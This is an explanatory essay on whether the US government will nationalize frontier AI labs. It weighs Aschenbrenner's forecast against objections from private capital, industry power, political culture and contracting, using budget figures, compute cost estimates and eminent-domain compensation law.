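# Political and economic objections to the forecast that the US government will nationalize AI companies

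## The forecast of a government takeover and the four objections to it

Nationalization means that a state takes over a private business or a whole industry. Some forecasters expect the US government to soon nationalize the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. These companies, known in the field as frontier AI labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All of them are in the private sector, and some are divisions of larger companies.

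The forecast is based on national security. Its proponents argue that if advanced AI becomes as important in war as nuclear weapons, no government will leave it to a few businesses in California. Critics accept much of this argument but doubt the conclusion for four political and economic reasons. They argue that private companies spend more on AI than Congress could plausibly provide, that the technology industry is politically powerful, that Americans dislike state ownership, and that both major parties would rather sign a contract with a company than seize it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a takeover.

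### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the forecast in June 2024 in *The Project*, the fourth essay of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the cognitive work people do. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a military conflict. He expects the government to respond in four steps.

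1. Alarm. AI improves in leaps until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations hasten the agreement, for instance a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that breaks into critical systems on its own. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns somber, and officials start to ask whether the country needs an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb.
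2. Merger. The leading labs "voluntarily" join a single national effort. The quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's. He has in mind the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were also voluntary in name.
3. Money. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and electric power.
4. The secure project. By late 2026, 2027 or 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up at record speed, and the government is at the helm.

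December 2026 falls within his window for the alarm and at the start of his window for the secure project. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

He also expects the government to start late and clumsily. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, officials set up a committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. His more recent example of a slow start followed by a sudden, enormous response is the arrival of Covid in early 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks.

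Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that a government AI project will come whether anyone likes it or not, but he also gives reasons to prefer one to alternatives such as outside regulation. His main reason is espionage. He thinks no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, because that would take vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and physical defense of the data centers, on a scale that only a state can manage. He suspects that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs will help set off the government project. He also thinks it absurd for a chief executive to have sole command of what he regards as the most powerful of all weapons, and he doubts that regulation, which takes years to write, could keep up with a situation that changes every week.

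He is much less definite about the project's legal form. He writes that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", though it might, and he expects something smoother. The labs' relation to the Pentagon, the US defense department, could resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, two companies that build military aircraft and belong to private shareholders. Or the labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government could set up a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts. He uses Boeing to show how this can leave room for private business. Boeing built the B-29 bomber in the Second World War, in a program that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from its long-range bombers to develop the 707 passenger jet. He notes that such an arrangement would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Companies may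 make components for nuclear weapons, but they may never possess a finished one.

The comparison with Boeing fits poorly with the rest of the essay. The Pentagon specifies what it wants from Boeing, inspects the work, pays for it and restricts who else may buy it, but Boeing's directors answer to shareholders. Aschenbrenner also wants a government chain of command over superintelligence, which is much more control than a customer has. Because he leaves the details for later, his forecast has two possible versions, and the objections affect them very differently. In the strong version, the government owns the merged lab or has the legal power to run it, while in the weak version the labs stay private and work under close federal direction.

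### Owning a lab and controlling it

Owning a company includes the right to sell it, take its profits and choose its directors, while controlling an AI lab means deciding what it trains next, who may use the result, when it goes on sale and who guards the files. Ownership and control usually go together, but a government can get a great deal of control without owning any shares. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth said the law would let the government compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's investors would have kept all their shares if he had carried out the threat.

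The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places seizure of a company at the far end of a range of government control. A government can stop well short of seizure and still gain custody of a model, authority over its release, or the final say over how the armed forces use it.

In 2024, critics of the Manhattan Project picture had already distinguished between total and soft nationalization. Total nationalization is the traditional kind, in which a government takes full ownership and control of private business. In soft nationalization, the government gradually uses many policy levers to increase its control over a private industry, without necessarily taking full ownership. These levers include inspectors who work inside a lab, federal approval before a large training run, and security clearances for researchers. The critics expect the government to use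 more of them as its national security concerns grow, and to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

Their scheme needs two adjustments before it can sort real cases. First, government shareholdings, which they count among the levers of soft nationalization, should have their own category. A shareholding gives the government a financial interest that inspections do not, and a small one may bring no control at all. Second, ordinary government purchases should also be separated out. Most American industries face plenty of regulation, and many sell to the government, without anyone calling them nationalized. The critics concede that the term fits many of their levers badly when the government uses only one.

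That makes four categories. The cases in the table all concern the same imaginary lab in San Francisco, which private investors own.

| Arrangement | What it means | An imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | The government buys goods or services from the lab. | The Department of Agriculture buys chatbot accounts for 50,000 employees. When the contract runs out, it can switch to a rival. |
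| Soft nationalization | Government control over the privately owned lab grows through rules, contracts and pressure, without ownership. | Federal inspectors move into the lab's offices, its researchers need security clearances, and it may not start a large training run until officials approve. Investors still own all of it. |
| Equity stake | The government holds shares in the lab, usually a minority. | The Commerce Department receives 10 percent of the shares in return for the use of federal land. It collects dividends and has no seat on the board. |
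| Formal takeover | The government acquires ownership of the lab, or legal power to run it. | Congress passes a law that transfers all the shares to a new federal agency and pays the investors for them. The agency appoints the head of research. |

Some cases fall near the boundary of a formal takeover. If a law installed a federal administrator as a lab's chief executive, that would be a formal takeover even if investors kept their shares, because the government would have the legal power to run the lab. Owning a majority of the voting shares would have the same effect, since the government could choose the directors. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own 50 percent of large AI companies. With exactly half the votes, it could block most decisions but could not force one through alone, so his plan falls on the line between an equity stake and a takeover. A golden share,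 a special share that carries a veto over certain major decisions, can give a government real control with almost no ownership.

The vocabulary also varies among writers. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a polemic from a free-market think tank, uses "hard" nationalization to mean outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes or partnerships that share a company's wealth with the public. A federal purchase of a tenth of OpenAI would be soft nationalization by this definition. Inspectors and security clearances, which are central to the 2024 definition, fit neither of R Street's terms.

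### Where the money comes from

The president cannot decide alone to spend money on AI. Under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation, a law in which Congress permits the government to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Like other laws, it must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, that an agency may not spend more than the sum in the law or spend it on something else. In general, it may not spend less either. Most appropriations cover a single year and pass through twelve subcommittees in each chamber, one for each of the twelve regular spending bills. For urgent needs that nobody foresaw, such as a natural disaster or a military operation, Congress can add a supplemental appropriation mid-year. A crash program in AI would probably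 begin with a supplemental appropriation.

Companies are not bound by this rule. When a technology company builds a data center or buys chips for it, the money counts as capital spending, or spending on assets that last for years. The company's managers and directors decide how much to spend, and they can pay from profits, borrow, or sell new shares without a vote in Congress.

Procurement, the government's purchase of goods and services from private suppliers, connects the two systems. The federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The contracts ranged from consulting services to aircraft carriers. This money, too, comes out of appropriations. But when the government buys a service, it pays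 the price of that service, and the supplier usually finds the capital for its own buildings and machines and recovers the cost from all its customers. If the government owned a lab, it would have to find the capital for the lab's next data center itself.

### The objection from private capital

Critics who stress money build on that difference between a customer and an owner. Their argument runs as follows.

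1. Work at the frontier of AI requires enormous capital spending every year, and private companies now supply it.
2. If the government took over the labs, it would owe their owners just compensation, the payment that the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Normally this is the fair market value.
3. It would then have to pay for the data centers and chips as well.
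4. It could do neither without appropriations, and Congress could not plausibly appropriate so much.
5. A formal takeover is therefore unlikely.

This objection is to the prediction that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner agrees that the cost would be that large but expects Congress to pay it, so the disagreement here is almost entirely about Congress rather than AI. The objection also depends on private funding ending once the government took charge, but a federally run lab might still have paying customers, and perhaps lenders.

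The objection does not apply to cheaper arrangements. Inspectors and security clearances cost the Treasury very little. In a joint venture, the cloud companies could keep paying for the computers while federal officials gained a say over their use. An equity stake could also cost little if the company gave the government shares in return for something other than cash.

### The objection from the industry's political power

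Here the obstacle is the people who would lose their companies.

1. A formal takeover needs elected politicians to act. The president has to want it, and Congress has at least to fund it.
2. The technology industry can influence these politicians by lobbying and by giving money to campaigns. It also has structural power, the influence that business has because governments depend on its investment, whether or not it lobbies.
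3. The owners and managers of the labs stand to lose so much from a takeover that they would use all this influence against it.
4. Their influence is great enough to stop it.
5. A formal takeover is therefore unlikely.

In Aschenbrenner's account, the labs join the merger more or less willingly. Critics expect the labs to fight it, and they expect the fight to continue into the vote on funding, where a company with allies in Congress has many chances to stop a bill.

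How hard the companies would fight depends on what the government asks of them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been privately pitching officials on a government ownership stake. A company that would go to court to prevent its own expropriation may welcome a federal shareholder, and welcome a large contract even more. This objection does not apply to anything the labs themselves ask for, which could include Aschenbrenner's joint venture if the terms were good enough.

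### The objection from American political culture

Hostility to state ownership might stop a takeover even if the money were there and the companies were weak.

1. American voters and officials are, on the whole, hostile to state ownership of business.
2. A politician who proposed to nationalize the labs would therefore pay for it in votes and allies.
3. Politicians avoid such a price unless something outweighs it.
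4. Alarm about AI is unlikely to outweigh it.
5. A formal takeover is therefore unlikely.

A critic can accept the whole first step of the forecast, including that officials will be frightened, and still deny that fear would lead them to choose government ownership of AI companies. Aschenbrenner says he believes in the American private sector and would almost never want heavy government involvement in an industry, but he presents AI as the exception. His forecast depends on officials who share his instincts making the same exception, and the critics' fourth premise is that they will not.

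R Street recently expressed this hostility, arguing that government ownership would replace market competition with political decisions and give officials power over what AI systems may say to the public. This is a reason not to nationalize AI companies. Predicting that the government won't do so also requires evidence for the first premise, that enough voters and officials share this hostility.

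If the hostility is only to government ownership, the objection doesn't rule out the weak version of the forecast, since a lab that works like a defense contractor still belongs to its shareholders. But some opponents, such as R Street, also condemn equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. If most of Washington took that view, the objection would rule out much more than a formal takeover.

### The objection from contracts and partnership

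The remaining objection concerns habit and convenience.

1. When the US government wants something from an important technology, administrations of both parties usually buy it from the companies that make it, or go into partnership with them.
2. Contracts and partnerships, backed by rules where necessary, would give the government most of what it wants from AI.
3. Officials who can get what they want by familiar means do not choose an unfamiliar and more expensive one.
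4. A formal takeover is therefore unlikely, unless the familiar means fail.

Critics who argue this way can accept the forecast's predictions of alarm and even of trillions in spending. They dispute only the last step, a secure project led by the government, and only in its strong version. They hardly dispute the weak version, because they themselves predict that the government and AI companies will have a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing.

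The Cairo Review describes how the government could extend its familiar means of control in stages. First it seeks visibility, through reporting duties and tests of new models. Next it makes permission conditional and gains a say over risky releases and who may use them. Then the labs and the state work more closely together, through classified development, secure facilities for some models, and government priority in the use of chips and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if the government finds these measures inadequate, or in a crisis. An executive order of June 2, 2026 belongs near the beginning of this sequence. According to Fortune, it asks but does not require AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release.

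By the end of that sequence, much of what Aschenbrenner forecast would exist, and private shareholders would still own the labs. His joint venture could go further and still avoid all four objections if private investors paid for it, the labs joined willingly and the government took no shares. It would then amount to a formal takeover if federal officials had the legal power to run it, but not if they had only the bargaining power of a very large customer. Aschenbrenner does not specify which they would have.

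## Private AI spending compared with what Congress appropriates

The objection from private capital is that Congress could not plausibly pay for frontier AI development. The obvious evidence is the budgets of the big technology companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending that year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These figures add up to $740 billion, close to the $745 billion that *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave in July as the expected total for the year.

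The federal figure to compare is discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress controls through annual appropriations. Other laws govern mandatory spending such as Social Security, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains in *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026). The federal figures in the table come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s February projections, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). They cover fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, and imply a GDP of about $31.9 trillion.

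| Annual spending, 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, capital spending | about 220 | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, capital spending | up to 205 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, capital spending | about 170 | 0.5% |
| Meta, capital spending | up to 145 | 0.5% |
| The four companies together | up to 740 | 2.3% |
| Federal discretionary spending | 1,880 | 5.9% |
| of which defense | 885 | 2.8% |
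| of which everything else | 996 | 3.1% |
| Federal interest payments | 1,039 | 3.3% |

The four companies together plan to spend less than the Pentagon does and about 39 percent as much as the whole discretionary budget, but far more than any federal program that resembles AI development. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to apply AI to scientific research. The money for it has to come out of what Congress gives the department, which in recent years has been roughly $50 billion a year. About half of that goes to nuclear weapons and related work. If the department spent its entire budget on the Genesis Mission, it would still spend less than a quarter of what Amazon plans to.

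Critics can also cite a larger number, Bloomberg's count of what the same four companies and Oracle have committed to spend in future. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this includes $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders, together about a tenth of a year's GDP. But some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the orders have nothing to do with data centers, so the total is a poor guide to what anyone would have to pay in a single year.

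Private money has limits too. According to Stanciuc, the spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash leaves the business than comes in. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the same five companies in June 2026 in its running collection *The finances of AI*. It found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They increasingly have to draw on savings or borrow, and the US Treasury can borrow more cheaply than they can.

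### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate the size of a government AI project. It describes a project, started by the US government, that pools private computing resources and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, or about $122 billion at the size of the 2025 economy. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion.

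They then worked out how much computation the Apollo-sized budget would buy.

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80 percent of it goes on hardware.
2. A dollar buys 22 billion arithmetic operations per second in the first year, the going rate for Nvidia's H100 chip. It buys 30 percent more each year after that.
3. At the end, all the chips work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). They run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic then doubles the output.

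The sum is 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho checked their budget-based estimate by starting from the supply of chips. They estimated that the United States already had $99 billion of AI hardware and would add about $230 billion a year. Pooled, the hardware would equal 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their main estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that of the largest model trained by mid-2025. The machines would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought that new gas-fired plants could supply it, with the Defense Production Act giving the project's orders priority.

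They assumed ample money and political support, so their estimate is not evidence of what Congress would do. Private spending has since grown so fast that a government budget that seemed extraordinary in July 2025 would now only slightly exceed Amazon's. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would be about $128 billion in 2026, and Apollo's would be about $255 billion. Each of the four companies now plans to spend more in a year than the Manhattan Project figure, and together they plan to spend nearly three times the Apollo figure.

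That helps the critics, but Berg and Ho also calculated that pooling the country's AI chips under one organization would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five, even if nobody built power plants any faster. They estimated that pooling alone would bring AI progress forward by about a year. A government pooling existing chips needs legal authority over them more than money for new ones, although it would probably owe the owners compensation.

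### What the industry total includes

To control frontier AI, a government would not have to take over Amazon's warehouses, which are part of the $220 billion, or most of the data centers. The big technology companies build data centers largely to rent computing power to other businesses and to run services of their own that have little to do with frontier models.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI. Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's chips went to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

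OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A government that took over either lab would take on its rental bill, and would have to finance data centers itself only where the lab builds its own or if the cloud companies stopped building for it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That is about 5 percent of the four companies' capital spending.

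### The annual cost of one lab, five labs and the whole build-out

At $40 billion a year, Anthropic's compute would cost about 0.1 percent of GDP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Labs also pay for salaries and other expenses, but the objection is based on their compute spending.

DeepMind and Meta's lab publish no separate compute bills, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so the total for the five must be partly estimated. One way is to assume that these three spend as much per unit of compute as OpenAI, and that their relative sizes have not changed since the end of 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), DeepMind had almost as many, which suggests it spends about $50 billion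 a year. Meta's lab may have used half of its parent's 2.3 million, which suggests about $34 billion, and xAI had about 650,000, which suggests $19 billion. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic brings the total to about $190 billion.

This is a rough figure. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million chips, which alone could put the total anywhere between $170 billion and $220 billion. Google also designs many of its own chips and probably pays less for them than OpenAI pays in rent. The total also includes some double counting, because xAI now rents one of its largest data centers to Anthropic.

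The cost would be much higher if the companies that rent out the data centers withdrew. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center takes $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some forecasters expected it to have 5 or 6 by the end of 2026. A government that financed that year's expansion would have needed roughly $140 billion to $175 billion, about four times the rental bill, because it would be paying upfront for equipment that lasts for years.

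| What the government pays for | Annual cost | Share of GDP | Compared with discretionary spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute, rented | about $40 billion | 0.1% | 2% |
| A year's new data centers for Anthropic | about $140–175 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 7–9% |
| Compute for the five leading labs, rented | about $190 billion | 0.6% | 10% |
| All capital spending by the four companies | up to $740 billion | 2.3% | 39% |
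| All AI capital spending worldwide | nearly $1 trillion | 3% | 53% |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate of the annual rate that spending would approach in 2026. A project to replace the entire build-out would cost more than the Pentagon's budget. Taking over one lab and continuing to rent its computers would cost less than a twentieth of that budget, not counting the price of the company.

Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, but its bill has been growing about fourfold a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to $160 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates the size of the company's existing commitments, though such deals usually run for several years. Epoch AI doubts that the labs can keep up this pace for long. They have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's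 chips, and once little is left to take, fourfold growth would require global capital spending to more than double every year. Until growth slows, though, each year of delay makes a takeover harder to afford, which matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast because it has the government starting late.

### Who would pay after a takeover

The Treasury would not have to cover all of these operating costs, because the labs have their own revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That is more than the roughly $90 billion the two spend on compute, although they also have other costs.

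If the government kept selling access to the models after nationalizing the labs, subscriptions and business contracts could pay for most of the compute. If it reserved the best models for the military and secret research, the labs would lose much of their revenue, but they would also need many fewer chips, since they use part of their compute to answer customers' requests.

Investors could also cover some of the cost. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the build-out, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Lenders were evidently willing to bet on future revenue. They might be less willing if federal officials could end commercial sales at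 any time, though Treasury loan guarantees might encourage them to lend.

Congress would have to appropriate much less to guarantee a loan than the loan's full amount, because under a 1990 law the government budgets only for the loss it expects on a guarantee. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of loans and expected to lose a tenth of the money, Congress would have to appropriate $10 billion.

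Congress could also let a nationalized lab keep its revenue and issue its own bonds. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, has funded its power system this way since 1959. But Congress has limited its bonds to $30 billion since 1979, which is less than the cost of a single one-gigawatt AI data center.

Critics therefore go too far when they assume that Congress would have to appropriate the full cost of data centers and chips. Congress would have to pass a law and probably provide some money to start with, but customers and lenders could supply much of the rest. The critics' assumption is most likely to hold for a secret project that sells nothing, which is close to what Aschenbrenner describes.

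### What the government can afford

The country can afford the AI build-out in the sense that it already pays for most of it, through the companies' customers and investors. If the government took over the spending, it would have to raise that money through taxes or borrowing instead.

Defense spending is low enough by historical standards to leave room for this, but other spending has already filled the gap. Defense averaged 4.1 percent of GDP from 1976 to 2025, according to CBO, against 2.8 percent in 2026. A return to the average would add about $415 billion a year to the defense budget, more than twice the compute bill of the five leading labs. Mandatory programs, however, have risen from an average of 11.2 percent of GDP over the same period to 14.2 percent, and interest from 2.1 percent to 3.3 percent.

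The government would almost certainly borrow the money. In February CBO expected a deficit of $1.85 trillion for fiscal year 2026, but *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months* (Revell, 2026) reports that the government had already borrowed $2 trillion after eleven months. Anthropic's compute would have added 2 percent to that total, the five labs' compute a little under 10 percent, and all the capital spending of the four big companies more than a third. CBO expected the Treasury to pay 4.1 percent on ten-year debt. At that rate, each year of borrowing to cover the four companies' capital spending would add about $30 billion to the annual interest bill.

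*Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) puts the deficit for October 2026 at $409 billion, $125 billion more than a year earlier. That month's borrowing would pay for Anthropic's compute for ten years at the current rate. Rainey quotes Maya MacGuineas, who leads a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, as saying that in the year just ended the national debt reached $40 trillion, the part held by the public grew larger than the economy, and interest payments exceeded defense spending.

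A government that borrows $2 trillion a year could still afford one lab, or even five. But paying for the whole build-out would increase the deficit by more than a third, and the spending would have no obvious end date.

### What Congress would vote for

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is a useful guide to what Congress will do for a strategic technology when there is no emergency. It provided about $53 billion over several years, mainly for semiconductor factories and research, and members of both parties voted for it. Anthropic's compute costs three-quarters of that amount in a single year. Congress authorized the program in January 2021 but did not fund it until August 2022. Over those 19 months, a compute bill that quadruples every year would grow about ninefold.

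Larger sums are conceivable for defense. CBO (2026) estimated in June that the president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would raise discretionary defense spending by $2.4 trillion over ten years, or an average of $240 billion a year. That is more than the compute bill of all five labs. But this is only a White House request, and the same budget would cut other discretionary spending by $2.6 trillion. An AI project funded with defense money would also have to compete with the Pentagon's other priorities.

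That competition was already fierce at the end of 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) lists some of what the White House wanted to attach to the next stopgap funding law, including more money for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes a Democratic proposal that would pay to replace used-up munitions but could block money for offensive operations against Iran. Democrats could make similar demands about an AI project, such as barring the military from using the project's models for domestic surveillance.

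They will soon have more power to do so. A party that controls both chambers and has a president willing to sign can pass some spending on its own through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) listed a reconciliation bill among the business awaiting Congress after the November elections. Democrats won the House in those elections and take control on January 3, 2027. From then on, funding a takeover would require the approval of a Democratic House and, unless Congress overrode a veto, a Republican president.

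Congress's delays in passing spending bills are a further obstacle. Two months into fiscal year 2027, it had not finished the twelve regular bills. A stopgap law was keeping agencies open until December 11, and if it lapsed, they would face their third shutdown of calendar year 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills, only about another stopgap until February or March.

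A stopgap normally holds agencies at their existing level of funding, and Congress has to write in any exceptions one by one. The White House has suggested a stopgap until March 31, which would leave agencies on old budgets for the first six months of the fiscal year. Compute costs growing at Anthropic's recent rate would double in that time, so a freeze that is an inconvenience for most agencies could be crippling for a nationalized lab.

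Congress could avoid this by appropriating several years' money at once, as it did for semiconductors, but it would then have to guess the cost in advance. If Congress had passed a law in late 2023 giving Anthropic ten times its 2023 compute spending every year, the company would have had $4.3 billion for 2026. It spent more than twice that in the third quarter alone.

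## What it would cost to buy the companies

In a takeover, the government would have to cover the companies' annual compute bills and also make a much larger one-time payment to their owners. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, but investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026. That is nearly as much as the federal discretionary budget for the year.

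The government would get a company for this price, so its loss would be the difference between the price and what the company was worth afterwards. With an AI lab, that difference could grow quickly. Critics who make the objection from private capital treat the whole price as the cost of a takeover.

### Just compensation

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court said that just compensation should leave the owner as well off financially as if the government had taken nothing. Courts normally measure this by fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash on the date of the taking. They exclude any special value the property has to the government, so a general's belief that a lab's next model will decide a war would not raise the price. The price would include what investors expect to earn from that model, because the share price already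 reflects those expectations.

The case concerned a strip of brush land in northern California that the government needed for a railroad, because a new dam would flood the old route. After Congress gave the project final authorization in August 1937, a settlement called Boomtown grew up in the area, and land prices rose. The Court held that the government did not have to pay the owners for any increase in value caused by the likelihood that it would take their land.

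The same principle protects owners when prices fall. Under *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), once the government has committed itself to a project, a court must disregard any loss of value caused by the coming takeover. The Court said in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970) that a project's own effect on the market may neither raise nor lower the compensation. Officials therefore could not announce a takeover of Anthropic, wait for its value to collapse, and pay the lower price. They could pay less if the value fell for another reason, such as a general market crash.

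Lawyers would fight over when the government became committed to the takeover. Suppose a lab loses a fifth of its value while officials threaten it, and another fifth after Congress passes a takeover law. The court would disregard the second fall when valuing the lab, so the owners would be compensated for it. To recover the first, they would have to prove that the government was already committed when it made the threats.

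The government and the company might also fight over who sets the price. Under the federal court rules that the Supreme Court applied in *Reynolds*, either side can ask for a jury, but the judge may appoint a three-person commission instead, and Congress may create a special tribunal. Congress would probably create a tribunal for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

The government need not wait for a final compensation figure before taking over the companies. A 1931 law lets it acquire land immediately by depositing its estimate of the compensation with the court. If the estimate proves too low, the government pays the difference with interest. In *Miller* the estimate was too high, and three owners had to give money back. The law covers only land, but Congress could write a similar one for shares.

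### What the labs are worth

Anthropic is the easiest lab to price because its shares trade every day. They closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which implies about 18 billion shares. In late November they traded at about $82 (Pejic, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, 2026). By December 4 they were 45 percent above the $83 offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026), which made the company worth about $2.17 trillion. The price to the government could have differed by almost $700 billion depending on which date in those two weeks it used.

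OpenAI has no public share price, but investors valued it at $852 billion in a funding round that closed in the spring, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and by early December it had secured only about $11 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). Because the legal test is what a willing buyer would pay, the government's lawyers would cite the investors who declined as evidence for a lower price.

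| Company | Latest value | Source of the value | What else a buyer would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $2.17 trillion | Share price, December 4 | Very little |
| OpenAI | up to $1.25 trillion | Unfinished funding round | Very little |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | about $1.95 trillion | Share price, November 19 | Rockets and a satellite network |
| Google DeepMind | unknown | None | Nothing, if Alphabet kept the rest |

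The first three add up to about $5.4 trillion, or a sixth of GDP. Much of the SpaceX figure has nothing to do with AI. When SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, the deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, a fifth of the combined company. A fifth of SpaceX's value in November would be $390 billion, but one can't tell from the share price whether investors still attribute a fifth of the company's value to xAI.

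DeepMind is even harder to price. It has no shares of its own, and much of what it earns appears in the accounts of other Google businesses. Pejic notes that Google bundles much of its AI for companies into Workspace, its office software, and Google Cloud. Google also designs its own chips and reaches consumers through its search engine and phones. An appraiser could start from the value of OpenAI, which has a similar amount of computing power, but DeepMind's models might be worth much more inside Google than to a company without a search engine. The Court in *Miller* conceded that valuing property with no recent sales is "at best, a guess by informed persons".

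Separating DeepMind from Google would add to the cost. When the government takes part of a tract of land, it must also pay for the value lost by separating that part from the rest, which lawyers loosely call severance damage. If a court applied the same rule to a company, Alphabet could claim for the harm to every Google product that runs on DeepMind's models. The government could reduce that claim by licensing the models back to Google, but it would then have to serve Google as a commercial customer.

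### Buying Anthropic with borrowed money

The table shows the interest the government would owe if Congress decided to buy all of Anthropic and the Treasury borrowed the full price. It assumes a rate of 4.1 percent, which CBO forecast in February for ten-year debt. Rates may be higher now, so the table also gives the interest at 5 percent.

| | At the first-day price | At the December 4 price |
|---|---|---|
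| Price, and new federal debt | $1.75 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| Yearly interest at 4.1 percent | $72 billion | $89 billion |
| Yearly interest at 5 percent | $88 billion | $109 billion |
| Initial net cost if Anthropic keeps all its value | $0 | $0 |
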